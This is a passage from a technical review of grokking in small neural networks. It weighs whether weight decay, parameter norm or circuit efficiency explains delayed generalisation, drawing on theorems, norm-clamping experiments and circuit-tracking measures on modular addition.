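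The theorem also complicates one of the simulation's results. Varma and colleagues report that the generalising circuit never grows in the run where it is less efficient, but with norms of 4 and 2 and $\kappa = 1.2$, it has a ninth of the weight at the minimum. Either the run ended before reaching the minimum or the growth was too small to notice. The test predictions would be wrong in both cases, since $w_M$ would still be far larger than $w_G$.

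### What the theorem assumes

The strongest assumption is that the circuits produce identical logits on the training data. They must match on the score of every wrong answer as well as the right one, but the trigonometric circuit gives each wrong answer a different score, in a regular pattern that a memorising circuit need not reproduce. If the logits differ, two circuits can complement each other, and a mixture may beat either one for reasons unrelated to efficiency. The key frequencies in modular addition complement each other in this way, so the theorem does not determine how many of them a network should keep.

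The model also treats the circuits as fixed: training can make a circuit stronger or weaker but cannot make it more efficient. Varma and colleagues examined a real run in which the estimated logits of both circuits rose between steps 200 and 1,500 while the total norm fell. They suggest that training was removing irrelevant parameters, which would mean that a circuit's efficiency changes during training. The total loss would still favour smaller norm for the same logits, but a fixed $P_i$ could no longer rank the circuits in advance.

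Adding the squared norms assumes separate parameters, but if two circuits use the same embedding, strengthening one may make the other cheaper.

It is also unclear which value of $\kappa$ describes a real network. The simulation's 1.2 does not correspond to any whole number of layers, and a plain two-layer network already has $\kappa = 2$. If the number of layers sets $\kappa$, nearly every network of interest should discard the memorising circuit completely. Yet some of the transformers that Varma and colleagues trained settled at middling test accuracy, apparently with a mixture of memorising and generalising circuits. The formula for $\kappa$ comes from networks much simpler than transformers, so I would trust the theorem's claim that more efficient circuits get more weight, but not the sharp change it predicts at $\kappa = 2$.

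Finally, the theorem describes only the global minimum, the point with the lowest total loss. For $\kappa < 2$ this hardly matters, because the total loss is a convex function of the weights and has no other minimum where training could get stuck. For $\kappa > 2$ it matters a great deal, because near zero a circuit's penalty rises faster than any benefit from its logits, so a network that only memorises is at a local minimum, though not the best one. Suppose $\kappa = 3$, the generalising circuit has norm 1 and the memorising circuit has norm 2. If the total weight stays the same, the generalising circuit has to supply more than 1/65 of it before further growth lowers the penalty. Below that share, decay would eliminate the generalising circuit even though it is the more efficient one.

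In that case, whether a network groks depends on how strong the generalising circuit is by the time the memorising one has fitted the data. A head start would then matter, as Ding and colleagues found it does among the Fourier frequencies, even if the circuits don't share a limited supply of parameter norm.

The location of the minimum also doesn't determine how long training takes to reach it. In the model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), generalisation can be delayed even without weight decay, while the strength of regularisation determines whether the network can reach a given test performance. The delay and the effect of the penalty may therefore need separate explanations.

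### Too little decay and too much

Theorem D.4 compares circuits that all fit the training data. With strong enough decay a network fits nothing, as Pearce and colleagues found on the thirty-digit task. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, adds this case to the comparison. (The similarity to Varma's name is a coincidence.)

The theorem is about three candidate networks: one that memorises ($M$), one that generalises ($G$) and one that has collapsed and ignores its input ($C$). Each has a data loss $\ell$ and a complexity $\omega$, which one can think of as half the squared norm. The total loss is $\ell + \alpha\omega$. The memorising network fits the training data at least as well as the generalising one, and the collapsed network fits it worst. The memorising network is also the most complex, and the collapsed network is the simplest.

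Plotted against $\alpha$, each candidate's total loss is a straight line that starts at $\ell$ and has slope $\omega$. The memorising network starts lowest but rises fastest. Its line crosses the generalising network's at

$$\alpha_{MG} = \frac{\ell_G-\ell_M}{\omega_M-\omega_G},$$

and the generalising network's line crosses the collapsed network's at

$$\alpha_{GC} = \frac{\ell_C-\ell_G}{\omega_G-\omega_C}.$$

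If $\alpha_{MG} < \alpha_{GC}$, the memorising network has the lowest total loss below $\alpha_{MG}$, the generalising network between the two thresholds, and the collapsed network above $\alpha_{GC}$.

Suppose the memorising network has a loss of 0.01 and a complexity of 100, and the generalising network has a loss of 0.02 and a complexity of 30. With 97 possible answers, a collapsed network that gives them all equal probability has a loss of $\ln 97 \approx 4.57$ and a complexity of 0. The thresholds are about 0.00014 and 0.15. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the total loss is 1.01 for the memorising network, 0.32 for the generalising network and 4.57 for the collapsed network, so the generalising network has the lowest total loss by a wide margin.

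Verma checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but there was little doubt about the mathematics, because three lines with these intercepts and slopes must cross this way whatever they represent. The theorem does not show that real networks fall into three such families, and it does not predict the thresholds, which Verma calls existence statements.

Experiments find three regimes. Verma trained 210 small transformers on addition modulo 97. Almost none grokked with a decay strength below about 0.016. Between 0.1 and 2, 90% to 100% did, and the time they took fell from 1,090 passes through the data to 83 as the strength increased. At a strength of 10, all the attention heads ended up with identical patterns. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports a similar sweep with ten runs at each strength. None grokked at 0.01 or below, all did from 0.1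 to 1, and none did at 5. At 2, only three did, whereas nearly all of Verma's networks grokked at that strength. Size also affects the upper limit, since Verma's largest model, with 85 million parameters, collapsed at a strength of 1.

The lower boundary in these experiments is probably not the theorem's $\alpha_{MG}$. That threshold is above zero only if the memorising network has a strictly lower data loss than the generalising one. But if the generalising circuit can produce the same training logits from less norm, as Varma and colleagues suppose, a generalising network can match the memorising network's data loss with a smaller penalty. Then $\ell_G = \ell_M$, the threshold is zero, and any weight decay favours generalising at the minimum of the total loss.

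A likelier explanation is that networks with weak decay run out of training time. In the sweep from *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, networks at a decay strength of 0.1 took about 12,700 steps to generalise. In the paper's theory, the delay is inversely proportional to the decay strength, so networks at 0.01 would have needed around 127,000 steps. The squared norm in the runs at 0.01 had fallen only from about 14,700 to 11,900, whereas it was below 2,000 in the networks that grokked at 0.1. Pracher and colleagues likewise derive a regime in which a network stays in memorisation only because training ends before the generalising features are strong enough.

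Verma makes a similar argument and obtains a formula for the lower boundary. If the norm has to complete 99% of its fall within $T$ steps, the required decay strength is

$$\alpha_c = \frac{\ln 100}{\eta\, s\, T},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $s$ is how many times faster the norm shrinks than decay alone would shrink it. Verma estimates $s = 18.6$ from one run. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $T = 20{,}000$ this gives 0.0124, close to the measured 0.0158. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because requiring 90% of the fall instead of 99% would halve the answer, and only three of five runs give a value of $s$ that fits. However, doubling the training time halves the threshold whatever the value of $s$. A boundary that moves with the length of training can't be a property of the minimum.

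This preserves a modified form of the idea that one penalty decides. Up to the point of collapse, the presence of a penalty determines which solution is best, and its strength determines how soon training reaches it. But when Verma continued training for 20,000 passes at a decay strength of 1, two of five networks lost the ability to generalise. Even the modified idea doesn't explain this, because a network that has reached the minimum of the total loss should stay there.

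The decay strengths in these experiments are also not the $\alpha$ of the theorems. A network whose parameters are all zero has no penalty and a data loss of $\ln 97$. A network at the minimum of the total loss must do at least as well, so its penalty cannot exceed $\ln 97$, and

$$\|\theta\|^2 \le \frac{2\ln 97}{\alpha} \approx \frac{9.1}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the norm could be at most about 3, but in Verma's main run at a decay strength of 1, it levelled off at about 28. Verma used AdamW, whose decoupled decay differs from the penalty in the theorems, so a plot of AdamW decay strengths does not show the theoretical thresholds.

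### Small norm and short programs

These arguments depend on the generalising solution having a smaller norm, which might be true only for modular addition. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a general version of the smaller-norm claim for an idealised kind of network.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, $K(f)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A function that follows a simple rule has low complexity however many inputs it covers, whereas an arbitrary table has to be written out in full. A program for modular addition fits on one line, but a network that stores the answers to 3,830 sums modulo 113 as unrelated facts needs $\log_2 113 \approx 6.8$ bits for each, or about 26,000 bits in total.

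Musat's networks are transformers that apply the same block repeatedly, with a memory that grows at each pass, so they can run any program. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed precision $\delta$. For the squared norm, the theorem is

$$\min_{\theta}\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\delta^2} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

where the minimum is over all networks that compute $f$, and $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows.

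The theorem relies heavily on the fixed precision. Every non-zero weight has magnitude at least $\delta$ and so adds at least $\delta^2$ to the squared norm, which means a network with a small norm must have few non-zero weights. The theorem is therefore mostly about how much information $n$ non-zero weights can hold.

1. *From network to program.* A program can reproduce the network from a list of its non-zero weights. After one deletes the unused neurons, about $\log_2 n$ bits are enough to say where each weight goes, and its value adds little. The program is about $n\log_2 n$ bits long. Since it cannot be shorter than $K(f)$, $n$ must be at least about $K(f)/\log_2 K(f)$.
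2. *From program to network.* Take the shortest program for $f$ and encode its bits in the positions of the non-zero entries of a large, mostly empty matrix. All these entries equal $\delta$, so only their positions carry information. A small additional circuit reads the matrix one entry at a time, and the rest of the network executes the program. This needs about $K(f)/\log_2 K(f)$ non-zero weights.

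The second half shows how far away the limit is. For a program of a million bits, $K/\log_2 K$ is about 50,000, but Musat's construction uses roughly 375,000 non-zero weights for the matrix alone. The weight count comes within a factor of two of the formula only for programs of more than ten trillion bits. A better construction might come that close for smaller programs, but the current theorem gives no useful number for a circuit that adds modulo 113.

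The networks in grokking experiments also differ from Musat's. They apply each layer once and cannot run arbitrary programs, and their weights are not restricted to multiples of a coarse step. Musat lists looping and constant precision as limits of the result, and adds that it covers only global minima and not training. Even if the generalising solution has the smallest norm, gradient descent may not find it.

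The strength of the penalty matters here in a way that it doesn't in Theorem D.4. Musat shows that minimising the total of data loss and penalty compresses the data about as well as the best possible program, provided the penalty strength grows with the logarithm of the task's complexity. The norm is smaller than the program length by a factor of $\log_2 K$, so the penalty has to be stronger by that factor for a bit of program to add as much to the total as a bit of error. If the penalty is too weak, a network can lower the total by memorising noise in its training data. In modular addition the labels contain no noise and the rule fits them perfectly, so this reason for memorising doesn't arise.

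The theorem and the efficiency theory also give different reasons why general solutions are favoured. Musat's networks output whichever symbol has the highest score, so widening the right answer's lead doesn't change the function, and a network needs no extra norm for confidence. The minimum norm depends on how long the function takes to describe. For Varma and colleagues, the memorising and generalising circuits both already give the right training answers, and the preference depends on how much norm each needs to give them confidently. A function with a short description will often need little norm for this too, but neither theorem proves that it must.

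## The view that norm is not what decides

Some networks grok while their parameter norm rises, and some grok without weight decay. Critics conclude that norm is a side effect of whatever drives grokking. They usually argue against a simpler claim than the efficiency theory, namely that a network generalises once its total norm has fallen into a suitable range.

### A suitable range of norm

The claim comes from Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*. They trained networks while rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value, and recorded the loss at each norm. Training loss, plotted against the norm, is L-shaped, high for very small norms and close to zero for all larger ones. Test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point near a critical norm $\|\theta\|_c$.

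A network that starts well above the critical norm soon finds a nearby solution that fits the training data. The data gradient then almost vanishes, and weight decay shrinks the norm exponentially. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\alpha$, the number of steps to reach the critical norm from a starting norm $\|\theta_0\|$ is

$$t \approx \frac{1}{\eta\alpha}\,\ln\frac{\|\theta_0\|}{\|\theta\|_c}.$$

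Liu and colleagues tested this on small networks that learned to imitate another small network from 100 examples. With initial weights at twice the usual size, the networks never generalised without decay, but they generalised late with weak decay and sooner with strong decay. At half the usual size, they generalised quickly whatever the decay. In the standard experiment on addition modulo 113, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to the decay strength over about two orders of magnitude. Holding the norm of the network in that experiment at 0.8 times its usual initial value almost removed the delay.

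The formula can't be the whole explanation, though. In the standard experiment, test accuracy rises after about 10,000 steps. Decay alone would shrink the norm by a factor of about 22,000 in that time, far more than it actually falls. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second stage, which begins once the norm is so small that the network barely fits the training data. The data gradient then cancels most of the decay, and the network drifts slowly towards a more orderly embedding. The total delay is still inversely proportional to $\eta\alpha$.

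In one of their own examples, they trained a network without weight decay to predict a property of small molecules, starting with weights three times the usual size. Test loss still dropped sharply at around 10,000 steps. They infer that something in the training process must have acted as a regulariser.

Their example with MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, has a different problem. To produce a delay, they enlarged the initial weights and trained on 1,000 of the 60,000 images. According to *Two Speeds of Learning*, this setup damages the network's internal representation early in training, and the delayed improvement is largely the final layer recovering from a bad fit. Test accuracy ends at around 80%. With ordinary initial weights and the full dataset, the delay disappears. So a large initial norm can delay generalisation on images, but this may have little to do with how one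 circuit replaces another in modular addition.

### Grokking while the norm rises

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) used almost the same set-up as the original grokking experiment on modular division, again without weight decay. The network fitted the training data by about step 300, but validation accuracy only started to improve after 100,000 steps.

In between, the norm of the last layer went through repeated cycles, called "slingshots". In each cycle, the norm grew quickly until training became unstable, then the training loss spiked and the norm levelled off. The features in the earlier layers hardly changed while the norm was growing and changed rapidly once it stopped. Generalisation almost always began around a slingshot. Adam adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator when it rescales gradients. Raising this constant to $10^{-5}$ removed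 both the slingshots and the grokking, at least for 500,000 steps.

This is only weak evidence against the importance of norm. Thilak and colleagues tracked only the last layer's norm. They also found that both weight decay and fixing the length of the last layer's weights and inputs gave similar generalisation much sooner and without the instability. They suggest that what matters most may be stopping the norm from growing out of control, which both methods do.

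*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, by Kumar and colleagues, has a cleaner counterexample because it uses plain gradient descent, where slingshots don't occur. A network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, trained on addition modulo 23 with squared error and no weight decay, groks while its total norm increases.

The training set contains 90% of all ordered pairs, so this test is less demanding than the standard one. For a missing sum such as 3 + 8, the training data usually includes 8 + 3, so a memorising circuit that ignores input order could get about 86% of the missing sums right. However, Kumar and colleagues also report a rising norm on a second task, where no such shortcut exists.

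Digit recognition gives the same result. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a three-layer network on a subset of MNIST without weight decay. Test accuracy rose after about 100,000 steps while the norm increased. They present this as confirmation of a 2024 study by Golechha, who found grokking without decay on MNIST and on film reviews and concluded that norm merely correlates with generalisation. Prakash and Martin then continued training to ten million steps, by which time test accuracy had fallen to about 50%. Adding weight decay made this fall smaller, so decay can matter for keeping a general solution even where the network finds one without it. (Their paper is a preprint by two people, and its MNIST recipe is modelled on the one that *Two Speeds of Learning* criticises.)

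### Lazy training

Kumar and colleagues propose that the delay comes from slow feature learning. If a network's parameters have moved only a little from their starting values $\theta_0$, its output is approximately

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This expression is linear in $\theta$, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, given by the gradients at the start of training. Researchers call this lazy training, in contrast to rich training, in which the features change. A lazy network may be able to fit its training examples with features that are useless for new examples, and it groks if it later learns better features.

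Their second task shows how this works. The inputs are random vectors with $D$ entries, and the correct output is $\frac{1}{2}(\beta\cdot x)^2$ for a fixed vector $\beta$. Each neuron computes $h + \frac{\epsilon}{2}h^2$ from its weighted input $h$. (This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to Adam's.) At the start of training, the network learns linear functions at a rate proportional to $1/D$ and quadratic ones at a rate proportional to $2\epsilon/D^2$. For $D = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, it learns linear functions 100 times as fast. But a linear function doesn't help predict the square, because it changes sign when $x$ does and the square doesn't. The network therefore fits its examples partly with a linear function, and test loss rises. Later its weights turn towards $\beta$ and test loss falls. With its initial features, the network would need on the order of $D^2/(2\epsilon) = 10{,}000$ examples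 to generalise, while a network that adapts its features needs far fewer.

They control how lazy a network is by multiplying its output by a constant $s$. If $s$ is large, a tiny change in the parameters is enough to fit the data, so the features barely change. Raising $s$ lengthened the delay and lowering it removed the delay, although the initial norm stayed the same. They got this result on the quadratic task, on MNIST, on the imitation task from *Omnigrok* and on the standard transformer for addition modulo 113, where grokking almost vanished at $s = 0.15$.

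They take this to show that norm isn't fundamental, and that a large initial norm matters only because it makes training lazy. I think the experiment shows less. In the simple $\kappa$-layer ReLU networks behind Theorem D.4, multiplying the output by $s$ has the same effect as multiplying every parameter by $s^{1/\kappa}$. Without weight decay, gradient descent with very small steps then follows the same path through the space of functions, only at a different speed. Changing the output scale at a fixed norm is thus equivalent to changing the norm at a fixed output scale. The transformer isn't exactly this kind of network, but the result suggests that norm matters relative to the size of the outputs it produces. That is a good objection to a universal critical norm, but a weak one to the efficiency theory, which compares norms with logits anyway.

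A strict version of the lazy-to-rich account is also hard to reconcile with the timing of feature learning, which is slow during the delay but has already begun. *Two Speeds of Learning* measures how easily a simple classifier can separate the answers using the network's last hidden layer. On modular addition, sparse parity and a permutation task, roughly 20% to 80% of the total improvement in this measure on training inputs comes before test accuracy starts to rise. On test inputs, the share is 5% to 50%.

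### Equal norms and other penalties

Minegishi and colleagues (2023) tested whether norm decides when a network generalises, using sparse subnetworks made by deleting most of a trained network's weights and retraining the rest from their original starting values. According to *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), such a subnetwork generalises faster than a dense network of equal norm. If norm decided the timing, the two should generalise at about the same time.

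This result rules out total norm as a sufficient explanation. It is compatible with the efficiency theory, because two networks with the same total norm can divide it very differently between memorising and generalising circuits. A subnetwork selected because it ended up generalising presumably has a head start in forming the generalising circuit. The comparison therefore shows that structure matters but doesn't rule out a role for efficiency.

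Notsawo and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual penalty with ones that favour sparse weights or low-rank weight matrices. Truong and colleagues report that this produced grokking, and that the ordinary norm often grew as the network generalised. One can extend the efficiency theory to these cases by measuring a circuit's weights with whichever penalty is in use. If the penalty is on absolute values, the favoured circuit is the one that needs the smallest sum of absolute values, and its sum of squares may be larger. The toy network of Pearce and colleagues grokked under this kind of penalty.

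The extension doesn't help explain another of their findings, that depth alone can cause grokking with no explicit penalty, or the runs of Kumar and colleagues. If there is no penalty, something else has to favour the efficient circuit.

### Efficiency without a penalty

For some networks, gradient descent itself does. In the layered ReLU networks described above, the logits are the product of a size and a direction:

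$$o^y(x;\theta) = \|\theta\|^{\kappa}\; o^y\!\left(x;\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right).$$

Dividing out the size leaves a measure of efficiency for the whole network, the normalised margin:

$$m(\theta) = \frac{1}{\|\theta\|^{\kappa}}\;\min_i\Big(o^{y_i^*}(x_i) - \max_{y\neq y_i^*} o^y(x_i)\Big),$$

where $y_i^*$ is the correct answer to training example $x_i$. The part in brackets is the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival, and the minimum picks out the example with the smallest lead. Suppose that a two-layer network has a norm of 10 and a smallest lead of 5. Its normalised margin is $5/10^2 = 0.05$. If the norm later doubles to 20 and the smallest lead grows to 40, the normalised margin is $40/20^2 = 0.1$. The network has become twice as efficient while its norm has doubled, so a rising norm doesn't by itself refute the efficiency theory.

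Soudry and colleagues proved that when a linear classifier is trained on separable data, gradient descent on a loss like cross-entropy turns the parameters towards the direction with the largest margin. Lyu and Li extended this to layered networks in 2019, but they proved only that training approaches a direction that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum, which may not have the largest margin. Thilak and colleagues cite a similar result for Adam without momentum.

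The process can be extremely slow. In the linear case, the distance to the largest margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. This makes it unsurprising that grokking without weight decay can take so long.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) used this to explain grokking. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), large initial weights first bias training towards the lazy solution, then a bias towards small norm or large margin takes over, helped by a little weight decay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses a similar sequence, in which a fast approach to the lazy solution is followed by a slow drift to the rich one, and notes that without weight decay the transition tends to come much later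 and less sharply. On this account, the network memorises first because training starts out lazy, and efficiency explains why it later moves away from that solution.

I think this is a legitimate defence of the efficiency theory for cross-entropy. Varma and colleagues defined efficiency as logits per unit of norm from the outset, so nobody had to redefine it after the counterexamples. The theory can also still be refuted. Measuring the normalised margin throughout a run without weight decay could show that the generalising solution has a smaller margin than the memorising solution it replaced. A theorem about where training ends up doesn't settle this, because a network may generalise long before it gets there.

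But under this defence, the theory no longer needs the norm to fall, and a rising norm no longer counts against it, so the easiest measurement is a much weaker test of the theory. And if the optimiser can favour efficient circuits without a penalty on the whole network, then adding the penalty only speeds up an outcome that training would have reached anyway, rather than deciding between the circuits.

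The defence also doesn't cover the cleanest counterexample. Kumar and colleagues used squared error, which penalizes overshooting a target as much as undershooting it by the same amount. Training therefore doesn't keep increasing the margin, and the margin theorems don't apply. All solutions that fit the data exactly have the same outputs on the training examples, so the more efficient one is the one with the smaller norm. If the norm kept rising after an exact fit, efficiency would be falling. But the early fit in their experiments is imperfect, so some of the rise may come from outputs that are still growing towards their targets, and a plot of total norm can't distinguish that growth from a loss of efficiency.

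Varma and colleagues can fairly reply that their theory concerns cross-entropy with weight decay and was never meant for this case. But then the theory explains only one of the ways a network can grok.

### How far the norm falls with weight decay

With weight decay, the norm normally falls before a network generalises. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks with two hidden layers on modular addition and division in 384 configurations, each with a single random seed. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 grokked.

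Kataria tracked the norm closely in 20 runs, of which 14 had a real delay between memorising and generalising. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation. The median ratio was 0.42, and half of the ratios lay between 0.31 and 0.54. The norm at memorisation did not predict when a network would generalise, but the rate at which the norm fell was a better predictor.

Every configuration had a decay strength of at least 0.1, so the norm should fall once a network has fitted its data, regardless of what made it generalise. The ratio of 0.42 describes grokking under weight decay but does not show what causes it. The ratio also varies too much to support a precise threshold, although Kataria conjectures that one exists between 0.3 and 0.5.

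The wider sweep is more awkward for *Omnigrok*. Kataria fits the time to generalise, $T$, as

$$T \propto H^{-0.27}\,D^{-2.04}\,\eta^{-0.50}\,\alpha^{-0.64},$$

where $H$ is the width of the network and $D$ is now the fraction of the data used for training. If the delay were inversely proportional to $\eta\alpha$, as Liu and colleagues derive, both of the last two exponents would be close to −1. Doubling the decay strength here shortens training by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 2. The formula explains 73% of the variance in $\log T$, and $T$ includes the time needed to memorise, so this isn't a direct contradiction. It does suggest that the time to generalise depends on more than how quickly decay shrinks the weights. Kataria worked alone, and I know of no replication.

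### Holding the norm fixed

Testing whether the fall in norm matters requires preventing it. Truong and colleagues did this with a one-hidden-layer network trained on 40% of the table for addition modulo 59, with a weight decay strength of 1. Without this intervention, the network grokked when its norm had fallen to about 54.6. This critical norm varied by only 1% to 2% as they changed the amount of training data, which at first seems to support *Omnigrok* strongly.

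They then repeated the runs with the same initial weights and the same data, but at some point after memorisation began to rescale the weights at every step, so that the norm stayed at a chosen multiple of 54.6. They ran 16 seeds at each setting. At a learning rate of 0.001, the median times to generalise were:

| Norm, relative to the critical norm | Norm | Median steps to generalise |
|---|---|---|
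| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at all of these norms, so the critical norm isn't a threshold they have to cross. But the time to grok increased roughly as $e^{7.5\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the norm relative to the critical one. Each additional 10% of norm about doubled the delay, up to $\rho \approx 1.25$, beyond which the increase was slower. At $\rho = 1.30$, no network had generalised by step 20,000. An experimenter who stopped there would have concluded that a high norm prevents grokking, which Truong and colleagues write that they had concluded in earlier work.

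Only a sustained change in the norm has this effect. Rescaling the weights once, to between 0.7 and 1.3 times the critical norm, and then training normally left the time to generalise within about 15% of the control, because the optimiser brought the norm back. Rescaling to the critical norm at every step caused no appreciable delay, so the rescaling itself does not slow the network down.

Another explanation is that a high norm just slows learning. An update of a given size turns a long parameter vector through a smaller angle than a short one, so the effective learning rate is lower. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), Lyle and colleagues call the causal role of weight norm unclear and argue that the effective learning rate is what matters. It is hard to see how this could account for the clamp results. Going from the lowest norm to the highest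 made the vector about 1.5 times as long and the delay 19 times as long, whereas raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the delay only by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2.

The clamp also stops the penalty from affecting the choice between circuits, though Truong and colleagues don't discuss this. When the norm is fixed, every solution has the same penalty. Weight decay shrinks all the weights by the same factor, and the rescaling immediately undoes it. Yet the networks still generalise. With cross-entropy, a network at a fixed norm lowers its data loss by getting larger leads from that norm, which means becoming more efficient. So the result counts against the idea that the penalty decides between circuits, and is quite good evidence that efficiency does. Efficiency might also explain the delay, since a higher norm gives larger logits, which make the gradient that remains after memorisation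 exponentially smaller. AdamW would partly compensate by scaling small gradients up. Truong and colleagues leave the derivation of the exponent to future work.

One of their claims conflicts with their own data. They argue that the long delays above the critical norm are not just the effect of weak regularisation, because no setting of weight decay brings a network to such norms. But they base this on a comparison that covers only decay strengths of 1 and above. Elsewhere in the paper, networks with a decay strength of 0.3 grok at a norm of about 63, the same as in the third row of the table. It is therefore unclear whether networks clamped at that norm grok more slowly than networks with weak decay. On sparse parity, they found that clamping the norm high gave the same delays as reducing the decay.

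The effect also depends on architecture. In a small attention model without layer normalisation, an operation that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, a 15% higher norm lengthened the delay from 6,608 steps to 73,966, a much steeper increase than in the first network. With layer normalisation, enlarging the weights before it barely changes the output, and the network no longer grokked at a consistent total norm. Holding the norm of any one group of weights too high delayed grokking by at most a factor of two. This again suggests that norm matters to the extent that it sets the size of the logits. Most large models have normalisation layers.

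The clamp study is a four-author preprint with public code, and as far as I know nobody has independently replicated it. It is still the most direct evidence on this question, because the other experiments either only measured the norm or changed it together with something else.

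## What happens to the memorising circuit during cleanup

Almost nothing of the memorising circuit is left by the end of the standard run on addition modulo 113. The generalising circuit may have displaced it, or weight decay may have gradually removed it once it was no longer needed. The order of events helps to decide between these explanations, but it is hard to infer from test accuracy, because a network can contain a working generalising circuit and still get new sums wrong.

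### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues therefore track the two circuits separately with two altered versions of the loss. Both start from the logits for all 12,769 pairs of numbers $(a, b)$. For each possible answer, the logits form a 113 × 113 grid, which a Fourier transform rewrites as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$.

Restricted loss is the loss computed after deleting everything except the constant term and the waves that make up $\cos(\omega_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(\omega_k(a+b))$ for the five key frequencies. It is low only if the trigonometric circuit gives the right answers by itself.

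The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. It is low if the rest of the network can fit the training data without the trigonometric circuit. The method relies on memorised answers being spread thinly over all the frequencies. For example, a lookup table that gives the right answer a logit of 10 on 30% of the pairs, and gives 0 everywhere else, would keep over 97% of that logit without the five key frequencies. A pure sum of the five cosines would lose everything and do no better than guessing, with a loss of $\ln 113 \approx 4.7$.

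Researchers can compute these measures only in hindsight, because they don't know the key frequencies until the network has settled on them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this is typical of progress measures, which they derive from the finished network and then apply to earlier checkpoints.

### The three phases

In the main run, the measures change as follows:

| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
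|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The generalising circuit thus forms well before test accuracy jumps. During circuit formation, the key frequencies alone predict better than the whole network, because the rest of the network adds wrong answers on unseen pairs. The four other networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with the same settings went through the same phases. All five finished memorising by about pass 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

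The name "cleanup" is partly misleading, because the memorising circuit starts to decline thousands of passes before that phase and only finishes declining during it. The excluded loss rises during circuit formation and then levels off, so the circuit loses much of its ability to fit the training data before cleanup begins. Training loss stays flat in the meantime because the trigonometric circuit compensates.

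Simple statistics explains why test accuracy then jumps even though both circuits change gradually. In a simple model, the trigonometric circuit puts the right answer for an unseen pair ahead of every wrong answer by $g$, while the memorising circuit adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$ to each of the 112 wrong answers. The network is right if none of the noise values exceeds $g$. The chance of this is 8% when $g = 2s$ and 99.6% when $g = 4s$, so halving the noise is enough to take the network from failure to near-perfect accuracy. At the standard settings, decay halves an unsupported parameter in about 700 steps.

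### Decay before cleanup

Weight decay seems to help the generalising circuit form, as well as remove what remains of the memorising circuit. In a typical run without weight decay, the network did not grok and the excluded loss never rose. Nanda and colleagues take this as a sign that the generalising circuit did not form at all.

That inference is weaker than it looks. Excluded loss measures how well the rest of the network fits the training data, so an intact memorising circuit would keep it low whether or not a second circuit had also formed. Restricted loss would be a better test, but it can't be computed for a network that never groks, because such a network has no key frequencies.

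Runs with stronger decay are better evidence that decay also speeds up the formation of the generalising circuit. With a decay strength of 3 instead of 1, networks grokked after about 3,000 passes. (Nanda and colleagues report 3,000 passes for a strength of 0.3 and 20,000 for 3, but they also write that less decay means slower grokking, so the two figures are probably swapped.) At a strength of 1, circuit formation alone took 8,000 passes in the main run. Faster cleanup could not have saved that much time, so formation must have been faster too. Nanda and colleagues likewise suspect that decay drives formation, because the sum of squared weights falls smoothly during formation before dropping sharply in cleanup.

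A network can generalise without clearing its weights of everything but the generalising circuit. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. With half the neurons switched off, all three networks reached over 99.95% test accuracy, but their embeddings were still spread over many frequencies. Their Gini coefficients were 0.20 to 0.26, compared with typically about 0.75 for networks trained with weight decay on the same task. The coefficient is 0 when the norm is spread evenly across frequencies and close to 1 when a few frequencies have nearly all of it. For high test accuracy, the remaining weights only have to stop disturbing the output on new pairs.

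### The two circuits' logits

In a run they picked at random, Varma and colleagues saw both circuits' logits rise while the parameter norm fell between steps 200 and 1,500. Training accuracy was already perfect at step 200, and by step 1,500 the generalising circuit gave the right answer a larger logit than the memorising circuit did. Test loss started to fall only around step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000.

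At first, the generalising circuit grew without weakening the memorising circuit. The memorising logit declined later and was close to zero by about step 4,000, before most of the improvement in test loss. Varma and colleagues expect that the network was still removing wrong answers that the memorising circuit gave on test inputs. Their measure would miss these because it includes only the logit of the right answer.

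A more serious flaw is that they measure memorisation only as a residual, which is what is left of the logits after they extract the part that matches the cosines at all 56 frequencies. But a memorising circuit also gives the right answers on the training pairs, so some of its output matches the cosines too. The lookup table from before, for example, has a logit of 10 on 30% of the pairs. The extraction in effect averages the logits over all pairs, seen and unseen, so it would attribute a logit of about 3 to a generalising circuit that doesn't exist and leave only about 7 for memorisation.

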